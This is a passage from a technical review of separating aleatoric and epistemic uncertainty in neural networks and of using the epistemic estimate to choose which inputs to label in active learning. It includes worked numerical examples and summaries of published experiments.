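Their test on real data used 1.2 million taxi trips in New York, with the logarithm of trip duration as the target. They divided the trips into 100 subsets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. The variance over all 500 networks averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seeds. An ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had an average epistemic estimate of 0.0083, so it captured about 64% of the full variance and 86% of the part due to seeds.

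The taxi data provide weaker evidence that misfit inflates the noise estimate. Nobody knows the true noise variance of a taxi trip, so Jiménez and colleagues took the average variance predicted by five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips as the reference. Any misfit that these networks share with the smaller ensemble counts as noise in both. The smaller ensemble's average noise variance of 0.122 differed from the reference by a negligible 0.0004. The gap was larger for trips with high estimated misfit, as expected if misfit inflates the estimate.

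### Correlated estimates

Another criticism of the split comes from work on classification. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy version of the decomposition to twelve methods on ImageNet. For every method, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 (1 means identical rankings, and 0 means unrelated ones). On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.93. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the two estimates capture the same kind of uncertainty in practice.

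However, true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also be correlated, since a function is usually harder to estimate where its targets are noisier. ImageNet, for example, has relatively few ambiguous images, so a classifier has less experience with the images whose labels are noisiest. To estimate how much correlation this makes unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues measured the correlation between human annotators' disagreement and the models' epistemic estimates, and found it was at most 0.45.

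That figure may be too low because it relies on the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and random errors in an estimate usually weaken its correlations. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used repeated human labels to measure the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and found a correlation of 0.87 between them on CIFAR-10 images and up to 0.62 on a group of other image datasets. A high correlation between the estimates therefore does not by itself show that the split has failed.

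A low correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates wouldn't show that a method had separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly. Mucsányi and colleagues obtained a correlation of only 0.15 by combining an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a score for how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. But a model's failure to fit the data can also lower the correlation. In the five-network example, this misfit raises the aleatoric estimate and leaves the epistemic estimate near zero, so the two could appear well separated on a dataset with many such inputs even though the split is wrong.

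### Is the distinction coherent?

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the trouble starts with the two labels, each of which covers several quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the spread of the data, the uncertainty that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited training data, or the average noise that the model predicts now. At the input in the five-network example, the spread of the data is 0.5 and the predicted noise is 1.5. The uncertainty after unlimited data would be 0.5 if the misfit disappeared and 1.5 if it persisted. "Epistemic uncertainty" can mean uncertainty about the model's parameters, the mutual information between target and model, or the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring.

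Bickford Smith and colleagues would start from the decision that the prediction is for and a loss that measures how bad each outcome is. Uncertainty is then the expected loss, under the model, of the best available action. If the action is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error, this is the variance of the predictive distribution. The reducible part is how much this uncertainty is expected to fall as new data arrive, which depends on the learning and data-collection methods. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat the model's accuracy and the spread of the data as separate quantities, because a model's uncertainty does not show whether its predictions are right.

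They regard the usual formulas as estimators that can be very inaccurate when data are limited. In simulations with simple models that would learn the truth given unlimited data, mutual information was a poor estimate of how much the entropy of the prediction eventually fell. They see the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates as another sign of inaccuracy, but the estimates may also be correlated because the true quantities are.

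This criticism applies more to the names and the estimators than to the decomposition of the squared error. In their framework, the excess loss is the model's expected loss minus the spread of the data. For the squared error, this is the reducible error, which is well defined whether or not one calls it epistemic uncertainty.

Young disputes the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data would remove. In his example, an input is either 0 or 1, and every training example has input 0, where the label is a fair coin toss. At input 1, the label always equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training examples provide no information about this bit, so mutual information, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, stays at its maximum at input 1 however many such examples one collects. A single label at input 1 would reduce it to zero.

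Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data are collected, and he proposes a separate category for uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce. He acknowledges that the conflict disappears if "more data" includes data from any source. Misfit raises a similar difficulty, because a network that keeps smoothing away the same feature may need a different architecture or less regularisation rather than more examples.

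Another objection is that noise is only a modelling choice. A coin follows the laws of mechanics, so its result looks random mainly because nobody measures the toss precisely enough. Young credits Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen (2009) with the view that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Many engineers accept this but keep the distinction because it is useful to know which errors they could reduce with the sensors they already have.

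The flattened sine wave partly supports the objection, because the variance output cannot distinguish noise from structure that the mean output has missed. But once the modeller has chosen the inputs and the data source, σ²(x) is fixed, and so is the true mean of 3.0 in the five-network example. She can choose to treat the remaining error as noise, but this does not make it irreducible.

### Replicate labels and other checks

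Two independent measurements at the same input reveal the noise without any model. Write them as y₁ = f + ε₁ and y₂ = f + ε₂. The true function cancels in the difference, which is ε₁ − ε₂ and has an expected square of 2σ². Therefore

E[½(y₁ − y₂)²] = σ².

In the five-network example, half the squared difference would average 0.5 over many pairs. The average prediction of 2.0 would have a mean squared error of 1.5 on new targets, and subtracting 0.5 leaves the squared misfit of 1.0. The same subtraction works for a separate model that predicts the size of the network's errors. Jiménez and colleagues note that such models are robust to misfit, but without an independent noise estimate they give only the sum of noise and error.

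A single pair gives only a rough estimate of the noise variance. If the noise is normal, the average of the halved squared differences over n pairs has a relative standard error of √(2/n), so it takes about 200 pairs to estimate one noise variance to within 10%. Most projects can't collect 200 pairs at every input, but they can spread the pairs over the inputs and fit a smooth variance function to the halved squared differences. This function might still smooth over real changes in the noise, but errors in the predicted mean cannot affect it.

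The repeated measurements must be independent given the recorded inputs. If a badly calibrated instrument adds the same error to both labels, the error cancels in their difference and the noise estimate is too low. Unrecorded variables also cancel when both measurements come from the same case. In the earlier example where y = x₁ + x₂ and x₂ is unrecorded, measuring one case twice gives a difference of zero, even though the noise variance given x₁ is 1. Estimating that variance requires measuring different cases with the same x₁. Similarly, two blood samples taken from one patient on the same morning show the measurement error, but not the variation between patients with the same recorded features.

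Pairs of neighbouring inputs are easier to obtain, because many datasets already contain them. For two neighbouring inputs x₁ and x₂, half the squared difference between their targets has an expected value equal to the average of their noise variances plus ½(f(x₁) − f(x₂))². The extra term is small where the function is smooth. Where the function oscillates quickly, a network is most likely to misfit, and neighbouring pairs can overestimate the noise in the same way as the network does.

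Simulated data avoid this problem, because the experimenter knows both f and σ². But a network's errors at different inputs are related, so the experimenter has to simulate many datasets and record how often the confidence interval contains f(x) at each input. Sluijterman and colleagues show this with a line through the origin, y = ax + ε, where a confidence interval for the slope a gives an interval for the function at every input. The function is inside its interval at every input if the true slope is inside the slope's interval, and otherwise it is outside at every input except zero. A perfect 95% method would score either 100% or about 0% on any one dataset.

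A simulation also tests a method only on the kind of function the experimenter chose. The experimenter can try to make the simulation realistic by fitting a network to real data and using its output as the true function. But that network may have smoothed away the features that cause misfit, in which case the test would make the method look better than it is.

If replicates are unavailable and the true function is unknown, a more flexible model can still put an upper limit on the noise. Any model's mean squared error on new data is the average noise variance plus the average reducible error, so apart from sampling error, it is at least as large as the noise variance. Suppose the five networks had a mean squared error of 1.5 on new targets, and a larger network had 0.7 on the same targets. At least 0.8 of the five networks' error would then have been reducible. If the larger network did no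 better, the error could be noise, or the larger network could have missed the same structure as the five. The comparison has to use held-out targets because a flexible model can memorise its training targets.

### Ensemble quantile regression

In *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression*, Ansari, Seidel and Babaei (2025) propose using an ensemble of networks to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Each network predicts a lower and an upper quantile of the target, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, instead of a mean and a variance. Training uses the *pinball loss*, which penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally. For the 95th percentile, a target above the prediction adds 19 times as much to the loss as a target the same distance below it, so the loss is lowest when 95% of targets fall below the prediction. The method estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the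 distance between the two quantiles and epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between the networks.

The method doesn't assume normally distributed noise, and Ansari and colleagues consider it more stable to train than the Gaussian likelihood loss. But changing the loss doesn't prevent misfit from being counted as noise. If a network fits a flat line to a noiseless sine wave of height 1, about 90% of the targets lie between −0.99 and 0.99, so the best quantiles it can predict are almost two units apart.

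Ansari and colleagues found that each estimate can rise in response to the other kind of uncertainty. They trained networks on noise-free data to predict the position of a robot arm's tip, leaving out a range of angles for one joint. The aleatoric estimate rose in the missing range. In a second simulation, two regions had no data and two others had noisy targets, and the epistemic estimate was high in all four. They attribute the high estimate in the noisy regions to each network seeing only part of the data and fitting the noise differently. They call this epistemic uncertainty false, but the disagreement between networks could be real variance over training runs, which more data would reduce.

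Their remedy is a procedure for collecting more data:

1. Rescale the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, add them, and mark the regions where the sum is high for every output.
2. Collect more examples in the marked regions and retrain.
3. Repeat, then compare the final map with the first one. Regions that are no longer marked were epistemic, and regions that remain are aleatoric.

In the simulation with four regions, only the two noisy ones remained after two rounds. In the robot simulation, the uncertainty disappeared after four.

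The separation comes from the new data, so the same procedure should work with an ordinary ensemble. The procedure is practical when a simulator can easily supply targets, as in both of these tests. When labels are hard to obtain, it defeats much of the purpose of separating the two uncertainties, because the user has to obtain labels in the noisy regions before learning that they are noisy.

The procedure could also misclassify persistent misfit. In the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, the noise estimate in the oscillating region was still too high after the training set grew from 50 to 500 examples. The procedure would have kept marking that region and eventually classified it as aleatoric. Collecting some of the new labels in pairs at the same input would guard against this, because half the squared difference between the two labels would be close to zero there.

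## The argument for labelling where epistemic uncertainty is high

Choosing inputs by their epistemic uncertainty should avoid the main expense of Ansari and colleagues' procedure, the labels it collects in noisy regions. The argument for doing so rests on three premises:

1. Labels at noisy inputs teach the model little.
2. The epistemic estimate shows where the model can still learn.
3. Labelling there lowers the error on the inputs that matter.

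The central idea is that an input's epistemic uncertainty reflects the usefulness of its label better than its aleatoric uncertainty does. Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) propose this as a conjecture in *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning*, where they study classification. It is plausible, but each premise needs qualifying.

### What one label teaches

Suppose the model's uncertainty about f(x) is a normal distribution with variance s², the epistemic variance, and the noise in a label is normal with a known variance σ². Before anyone measures the label, its predicted variance is s² + σ². If f(x) were known, only σ² would remain. A normal distribution with variance v has entropy ½ log(2πev), so knowing f(x) would lower the entropy of the label by

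½ log(2πe(s² + σ²)) − ½ log(2πeσ²) = ½ log(1 + s²/σ²).

Mutual information is symmetric, so observing the label lowers the entropy of f(x) by the same amount. This reduction is the *information gain* from one label, measured in nats. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since a label reduces the epistemic variance from s² to s²σ²/(s² + σ²), and half the logarithm of the ratio of the old variance to the new is the expression above.

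The table compares two inputs.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic variance s² | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise variance σ² | 9 | 0.1 |
| Total variance | 10 | 0.6 |
| Information gain from one label | 0.05 nats | 0.90 nats |
| Epistemic variance after one label | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Ranking by total uncertainty or by epistemic variance selects A, while ranking by information gain selects B. It would take 45 labels at A to provide as much information as one label at B.

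A rule that seeks epistemic uncertainty therefore needs a good noise estimate and cannot simply leave noise out of its acquisition score, because noise limits how much epistemic uncertainty a label can remove. If the model treated misfit as noise and its noise estimate at B rose from 0.1 to 1.1, the calculated gain there would fall to 0.19 nats. If the estimated noise variance at A collapsed to 0.01, the calculated gain there would be 2.3 nats, and the rule would wrongly choose A. The noise estimate affects the ranking unless it is the same at every input, in which case total variance, epistemic variance and information gain all rank the inputs in the same order.

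The first premise is true when the noise is large relative to the epistemic variance. With σ² = 9 and s² = 100, a label provides 1.25 nats of information, more than at B. The formula also treats the noise variance as known. Someone who needs accurate prediction intervals may want labels at noisy inputs to estimate the noise variance there, and the formula does not count that information.

Information gain also differs from the reduction in squared error, because it depends on the proportion by which the epistemic variance falls rather than the absolute amount. One label lowers the variance by s⁴/(s² + σ²), which is 0.10 at A and 0.42 at B, so both measures are higher at B. But an input with s² = 4 and σ² = 4 has an information gain of 0.35 nats, less than at B, although a label there lowers the variance by 2.

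### Information about the parameters

In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) derived three criteria, each measuring the information gained about a different quantity. The total information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the model's parameters. In Bayesian linear regression with normal noise, a label at x multiplies the determinant of the weights' inverse covariance matrix by 1 + s²/σ², where s² is the epistemic variance of f(x) and σ² is the noise variance. The entropy of the weights therefore falls by ½ log(1 + s²/σ²). The entropy of f(x) falls by the same amount, because the label depends on the weights only through f(x).

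When the noise is constant, this criterion selects the input with the largest epistemic variance. In the earlier example of lines through the origin, that variance was x²/10, so the criterion would always select the input furthest from zero, however rarely such an input occurs.

For most models, the fall in parameter entropy has no simple formula. Calculating it directly would mean updating the model for every candidate and every possible label. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses the symmetry of mutual information to replace this calculation with the entropy version of the epistemic estimate, which requires only the current models. The method is called *Bayesian active learning by disagreement*, or BALD, because its score is high where plausible models disagree about the label but each model's own prediction has fairly low uncertainty.

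*Uncertainty sampling* scores an input by the uncertainty of the model's prediction for it. For Gaussian processes, *Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) equates this score with the first term of BALD, the entropy of the combined prediction. BALD then subtracts the entropy due to noise. Without this subtraction, an input can score highly just because its labels are noisy.

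BALD can be useful even though it estimates the long-run fall in predictive uncertainty badly. In the simulations in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, it was closer to the information that the next observation would actually provide about the parameters. Active learning usually plans only one step ahead, so that information is more relevant than the long-run fall.

### Uncertain inputs that are not worth labelling

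A label can teach a model a lot without improving any prediction the user needs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. The model is a Gaussian process in which f(x) has a prior variance of 1, the noise variance is 1, and the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is exp(−(x − x′)²). The user wants predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 but collects labels at M, 2M and so on up to M².

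With M = 10, the labels are at 10, 20, …, 100. The function values at these inputs are practically independent because the inputs are so far apart, so each label gives ½ log 2, or about 0.35 nats, of information about the function, and the ten together give about 3.5. But the nearest label is 9 units from the interval of interest, so its covariance with any function value there is at most exp(−81), and the labels give almost no information about the predictions the user wants. As M grows, the information about the function increases without limit, while the information about those predictions goes to zero.

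Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, choose the input whose label would most reduce the average variance over a set of *reference points*, drawn from the distribution of future inputs. In the Gaussian case, the effect on each reference point is simple. If c is the covariance between the model's uncertain values of f at x and at x*, a label at x lowers the epistemic variance at x* by

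c² / (s² + σ²),

where s² and σ² belong to x. A label therefore helps elsewhere only if the model's errors at the two inputs are related.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely future inputs. One of them, C, has an epistemic variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, and its function value is unrelated to the others. Labelling C gives an information gain of 1.20 nats, more than the 0.90 from labelling B. But it lowers the epistemic variance only at C, by 0.91, so the average epistemic variance over the 1,000 inputs falls by 0.0009. Suppose also that B belongs to a cluster of 200 similar inputs, each with an epistemic variance of 0.5, and that the other 199 each have a covariance of 0.45 with B. Labelling B lowers the variance by 0.42 at B and by 0.34 at each of the other 199, so the average falls by 0.068, about 74 times as much as from labelling C.

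If C never occurs in use, its label is useless for prediction. If C is rare but a mistake there would have very serious consequences, the user should give it more weight in the average.

Roy and McCallum, in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, argue that uncertainty sampling often fails because it selects such outliers. Their alternative, *expected error reduction*, estimates the effect of each label by retraining. They developed it for classifying documents:

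1. For each input in the pool, add it to the training set with one of its possible labels and retrain.
2. Estimate the retrained model's error on the rest of the pool.
3. Repeat for the other possible labels, and average the errors, weighted by the current model's probabilities for those labels.
4. Request the label of the input with the lowest average.

With two classes and a pool of 10,000 documents, a direct implementation would require 20,000 retrained models and about 200 million predictions to choose one document to label. Roy and McCallum reduced the computation by using naive Bayes, a simple classifier that can add an example by updating a few counts, and suggested estimating the error on only a few hundred documents. There is no comparably fast way to retrain a deep network.

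The error estimates also come from the model, because the true labels in the pool are unknown. In effect, the rule favours labels that would make the model more certain. Roy and McCallum defend this by arguing that the most useful labels usually agree with most of what the model already predicts. If the model is confidently wrong, however, its estimate of the remaining error will be too low. Naive Bayes tends to be overconfident, so they averaged the predictions of several versions trained on bootstrap samples.

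Expected error reduction also shows why a perfect epistemic estimate would not be a perfect acquisition score. Paplhám and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty, defined as reducible error, describes the current model at one input. The value of a label, however, depends on how the retrained model's error changes over all future inputs. In their experiments, selecting images by the true reducible error did not consistently beat random selection.

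Bickford Smith and colleagues aim at future inputs without retraining. Their *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG, is the information that a label at x should provide about the label at a randomly drawn future input. If both labels are normal and have correlation ρ, the information is

−½ log(1 − ρ²).

In the example, the labels at B and at another member of its cluster each have variance 0.6, so ρ = 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 and the information is 0.41 nats. Averaged over all 1,000 future inputs, the score is about 0.083 for B and 0.0009 for C. One of MacKay's criteria, the *mean marginal information gain*, was similar but used a fixed set of inputs rather than a distribution.

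To calculate EPIG, the user needs a sample of future inputs but not their labels. The user can therefore target inputs that nobody is allowed to label, for instance for privacy reasons, by labelling related ones. If no sample of future inputs exists, Bickford Smith and colleagues draw the target inputs from the pool. BALD does not depend on which inputs will occur in use, and they found that it did worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains a greater number of obscure inputs to select.

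### When the epistemic estimate points to the wrong place

All of these scores depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. MacKay warns in his abstract that his criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, and that this may be their main weakness. Cohn and colleagues likewise assume that the squared misfit is negligible compared with the rest of the reducible error. If an ensemble has smoothed away part of the function, its members agree there, and a rule based on disagreement will select points elsewhere for labelling.

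Cohn's *Minimizing Statistical Bias with Queries* proposes choosing which inputs to label so as to reduce the misfit instead of the variance. One version trains a second model on the first model's residuals for left-out examples, as in cross-fitting. The second model estimates the first model's error at each candidate input, which gives a guess at the true label there. For each candidate, the method calculates how adding the guessed label to the training data would change the predictions at a set of reference points. It then selects the candidate that should leave the smallest average squared misfit at those points.

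This did better than variance minimisation when Cohn applied it to a simulated robot arm. He used locally weighted regression, which fits a separate line around each input, rather than a neural network. He considers the approach justified when noise is only a small part of the error. When the noise is large, the second model would have to average many residuals to detect a misfit, which is difficult when labels are scarce.

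At the start of active learning, even a well-chosen model has little data from which to estimate its uncertainty. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Model-based Design for GPs* recommends spreading the first inputs evenly when little is known about the function, because model-based designs rely on assumptions that are often wrong when made before any data arrive. The same reasoning supports training a neural network on random or evenly spread inputs first and using its epistemic uncertainty estimates to select inputs only later. Continuing to label a few random inputs can also reveal errors where the ensemble's members agree.

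### Near-duplicates in a batch

Retraining a deep network after every label takes too long, so most users select a batch of inputs at once. The simplest way is to choose the inputs with the highest scores. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that applying BALD this way amounts to adding up the individual scores, which treats the labels as if the information they provide didn't overlap.

Suppose the pool contains an almost exact copy of B. The two points each have an information gain of 0.90 nats, so their gains sum to 1.79. But two labels at practically the same input are equivalent to one measurement with half the noise variance, so their joint gain is only ½ log(1 + 0.5/0.05), or 1.20. For ten such points, the gains would sum to 8.96 nats, while the joint gain would be 1.97.

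BatchBALD scores the whole batch by the mutual information between all its labels and the model's parameters. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) describes this as the joint entropy of the predicted labels minus the average entropy that remains when the parameters are known. For a regression model with normal uncertainty and the same noise variance σ² at every input, the score is

½ log det(I + K/σ²),

where K is the matrix of epistemic variances and covariances for the inputs in the batch, and I is the identity matrix. If the inputs are unrelated, K has zeros off the diagonal and the formula reduces to the sum of the individual gains. If they are near-duplicates, the large covariances lower the determinant.

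The batch can be built one input at a time. Once B is chosen, the epistemic variance at the copy falls from 0.5 to 0.083, so a label there would add only 0.30 nats. An unrelated input with an epistemic variance of 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.1 would add 0.55 nats, so it is the better second choice, even though it scores lower than the copy when each is scored alone. No labels are needed between choices, because in Bayesian linear regression with known noise the epistemic variance does not depend on the targets.

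The method depends on good covariance estimates, and a small ensemble estimates most covariances poorly. With five networks, K has rank at most four, even for a batch of 100 inputs, because the networks' deviations from their average always sum to zero. Two unrelated inputs can then look like duplicates by chance. In classification, the difficulty is that computing the joint entropy exactly requires summing over every combination of labels. A batch of five inputs with ten classes has 100,000 combinations.

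### Selected data are not a random sample

Active learning labels some kinds of input more often than they will occur in use, but this need not bias the predictions. If the choice of what to label depends only on the inputs and on earlier labels, the distribution of y at each x stays the same, so a model that can fit the function everywhere can still learn it. A model that cannot fit it everywhere will fit some inputs at the expense of others, and the selected data affect which inputs it fits better.

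Suppose a model predicts the same number for every input, and the true target is 0 for one group of inputs, which makes up 90% of future cases, and 1 for the other group, which makes up 10%. If the model is trained on a random sample to minimise squared error, it predicts 0.1 and has a mean squared error of 0.09. If the selection rule labels both groups equally often, the model predicts 0.5 and its mean squared error on future cases rises to 0.25.

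Nguyen and colleagues give a classification example with two binary features, so only four different inputs exist. Uncertainty sampling keeps selecting the input where the classes are most evenly balanced. Naive Bayes estimates how common each class is by counting labels, so its estimate for class 0 drifts from the correct 30% to about 40%, the proportion at that single input. The finished model then predicts the wrong class for another input, where it gives class 0 a probability of 0.45 instead of the true 0.63. Nguyen and colleagues think naive Bayes is especially vulnerable because it relies directly on these counts.

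Selection also distorts error estimates. In the simple example, a prediction of 0.1 has a true mean squared error of 0.09, but its average squared error on the selected data is 0.41. Cohn and colleagues warn about this problem for cross-validation used to choose the amount of smoothing, because cross-validation assumes representative training inputs. If the held-out examples come from the selected data, the same problem affects early stopping and the choice of a constant for rescaling predicted variances.

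*Importance weighting* corrects for the selection by multiplying the loss at each labelled input by

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p is the density of future inputs and q is the density of the selected ones. Averaged over selected inputs, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss averaged over future inputs, because q cancels. In the example, the common group gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the rare group 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This restores both the prediction of 0.1 and the error estimate of 0.09.

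The correction works only if every future input has some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the highest score gives the other inputs no chance, and weighting cannot replace their missing labels. The user can instead draw inputs at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, and record those probabilities. Even then, an input selected a hundredth as often as it occurs has a weight of 100, so a few such labels can dominate the average and make it very unstable. Weighting may also hardly change what a network learns if the network fits every training target exactly, because its squared error on those targets is then zero with any weights.

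Weighting also cannot make a selected dataset equally useful for every later model. Van Tulder (2012), in *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning*, argues that every selection strategy must undersample some regions, and that a classifier that depends on those regions would learn more from a random sample. This matters when a team plans to replace its model but keep the labels. The simplest safeguard for measuring error is a separate random test set, though it uses part of the labelling budget.

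### Choosing among examples that already have labels

When the targets are already known, a selection rule can use the model's actual residuals. The table shows three such examples, with typical values.

| | Noisy, function learned | Clean, not yet learned | Clean, already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residual | 9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Predicted variance | 9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Squared residual of a holdout model | 9 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
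| Reducible holdout loss | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |

Selecting the examples with the highest loss favours inputs with noisy targets, even where the network can learn almost nothing more from them. It also changes the distribution of targets at each input, because targets with large noise are selected more often. Suppose the network has learned the function and the noise is normal with variance 1. If the rule keeps the half of the examples with the largest absolute residuals, the noise variance among them is about 1.86, and a variance output trained on them will be far too high. If it keeps the half with the smallest absolute residuals, the noise variance is about 0.14.

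The predicted variance does not depend on the noise in an individual target, but selecting examples with the highest predicted variance still favours noisy inputs. Selecting those with the lowest avoids noisy inputs and favours examples that the network already predicts well. It also skips clean examples that the network has not learned, because its errors on them have raised the predicted variance. Loss attenuation has a similar effect but discards no examples.

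*Reducible holdout loss* scores an example by the network's loss minus the loss of a second model trained on separate labelled data. If noise makes the target unpredictable, both losses are high and the difference is small. The score is large where the network predicts badly but the second model's lower loss shows that a better prediction is possible.

For the squared error, let a be the gap between the true function and the network's prediction, b the gap for the second model, and ε the noise in the target. The score is then

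(a + ε)² − (b + ε)² = a² − b² + 2ε(a − b).

The noise cancels only on average, so it still affects individual scores. With a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 3, the score has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A rule that picks the highest scores from a large dataset will therefore still select some noisy examples, because their noise happens to make the second model look better.

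The second model also has to be accurate where the network makes errors. If both smooth away the same feature, their losses there are about equal, and the rule discards the examples that could correct the error. For the same reason, it discards rare kinds of examples that are missing from the second model's training data.

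## Experiments on whether uncertainty-based selection improves learning

An epistemic acquisition score can be useful because it produces a more accurate model than random selection does with the same number of labels, or because it outperforms total uncertainty, which also includes the noise. Neither result implies the other. Depeweg and colleagues warned that selecting by total variance can repeatedly pick points from the same noisy region. A rule that does this may be worse than random selection, and outperforming it would then show only that the epistemic score avoids that mistake.

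The experiment also has to use the same model for uncertainty-based and random selection. If an ensemble trained on points it selected beats a single network trained on randomly selected points, the improvement may come from using an ensemble rather than from the selection method.

### Epistemic against total variance in regression

*Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) compared the two scores on five regression datasets. It used *prior-fitted networks* (PFNs), which train once on a very large number of simulated datasets. The user then gives the network a real dataset and a new x as input, and the network predicts the target in a single pass without changing its weights. The user can therefore choose points to label one at a time, adding each labelled point to the input without retraining the network.

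An ordinary PFN learns to predict noisy targets. This determines the total uncertainty but, as in evidential regression, not how it divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Bergna and colleagues prove that when the predictive distribution is normal, every division of the total fits equally well. With simulated data, however, the true function and noise variance are known. The *decoupled* version therefore has one output for the distribution of f(x) and another for the noise variance, and training compares each with the simulated truth. A third loss term keeps the combined prediction accurate for noisy targets. The variance of the distribution of f(x) is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

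Noise estimates usually include the model's fitting error because the variance output learns only from the model's own residuals. Here, comparing the estimate with the true noise variance counteracts this, although the third loss term still depends on how far noisy targets fall from the prediction. Bergna and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on how closely real data resemble the simulations. If a real function oscillates faster than almost all the simulated ones, the network could still treat the oscillation as noise.

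The noise output is also too low on average, because its loss is the squared error of the log variance. If the noise variance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, the output that minimizes the expected loss is the geometric mean, 1, although the average variance is 5.05. The acquisition score uses only the first output, so this error doesn't affect the selection directly.

Bergna and colleagues fine-tuned two public models, TabICL and TabPFN, on the same simulated tasks, once in the decoupled way and once in the ordinary way. Each run started with 1,024 labelled examples and added another 1,024, one at a time, from a pool of 5,000. The decoupled models selected the input with the highest epistemic variance, and the ordinary models selected the one with the highest total variance. The table gives the final test RMSE, with epistemic selection first in each cell and total variance second.

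| Dataset | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| California | 0.4772 / 0.4783 | 0.4788 / 0.4795 |
| Kin8nm | 0.0796 / 0.0805 | 0.0802 / 0.0810 |
| NYC Taxi | 3.128 / 3.130 | 3.18 / 3.20 |
| Airlines | 1.9046 / 1.9040 | 1.9075 / 1.9082 |
| Year | 9.415 / 9.413 | 9.430 / 9.425 |

Epistemic selection had the lower error in seven of the ten comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, it would have the lower error in at least seven of ten independent comparisons about 17% of the time. These ten are not independent, because they share five datasets. The largest gaps, on Kin8nm, are about 1%, and every gap is smaller than the standard deviation over repeated runs.

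The comparison doesn't fully isolate the selection rule either. The decoupled and ordinary models were trained differently, so they might have made slightly different predictions even from the same labels. A supplementary experiment avoids this by using one decoupled TabICL model with several acquisition scores, including random selection. Bergna and colleagues describe the results as mixed, with no score best on every dataset. Epistemic selection substantially outperformed random selection on three of the five datasets (California, NYC Taxi and Airlines).

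Selecting data by epistemic variance improved more clearly on random selection than on selection by total variance. On the Airlines data, total variance led to almost the same error as epistemic variance in the main comparison, so it probably beat random selection too. Selecting by total variance may keep choosing points from noisy regions in other datasets, but there is little sign of this in the five datasets tested.

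Bergna and colleagues found larger differences in a related task, searching for the settings that minimise a machine learning model's error. They used eight such tasks and deliberately made most of them noisy, for instance by changing the split between training and validation data from one evaluation to the next. Their score, called *expected improvement*, favours settings that might beat the best one so far. After 100 evaluations, the TabICL version that used epistemic variance had found better settings than the version that used total variance in five of the eight tasks, and the same was true for TabPFN in four. The largest gap was for a random forest on diabetes data, where the shortfall from the best possible setting averaged 1.06 with epistemic variance and 1.50 with total variance, although the standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.65. This kind of search needs accurate predictions only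 near the optimum, so it is weak evidence about learning the whole function.

### When some noisy labels help

*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding a little noise to the score helped. Two of its datasets, WeChat and KuaiRec, record how much of a short video people watched, and the third covers Uber rides. Many WeChat users either skip a video at once or watch it to the end, so the targets cluster near 0 and 1. A mean-variance network would predict a mean between the clusters, where there are few targets, and a large variance to cover both. The model instead predicts 100 quantiles of the target and calculates the epistemic variance with a last-layer method.

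As a check, the paper compares this variance between WeChat users. It is highest for users with fewer than 20 past interactions and falls steadily as the number of interactions increases.

Selection began with 20% of the training data and continued until the model had 70%, or 560,000 of 800,000 examples for WeChat and KuaiRec and about 84,000 of 120,000 for Uber. The paper tests four scores:

- the epistemic variance;
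- the epistemic variance as a share of the total variance;
- the disagreement between 25 passes with dropout;
- a *hybrid* score, which is the epistemic variance plus γ times the noise variance, where γ is 0.1 for WeChat and 0.2 for the other two datasets.

The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test data, so lower is better.

| | WeChat | KuaiRec | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the training data | 2.0261 | 1.7502 | 1.7919 |
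| Epistemic variance | 2.0283 | 1.7662 | 1.7848 |
| Epistemic share | 2.0277 | 2.0450 | 1.7853 |
| Dropout disagreement | 2.0258 | 1.8175 | 1.7851 |
| Hybrid | 2.0206 | 1.7423 | 1.7840 |

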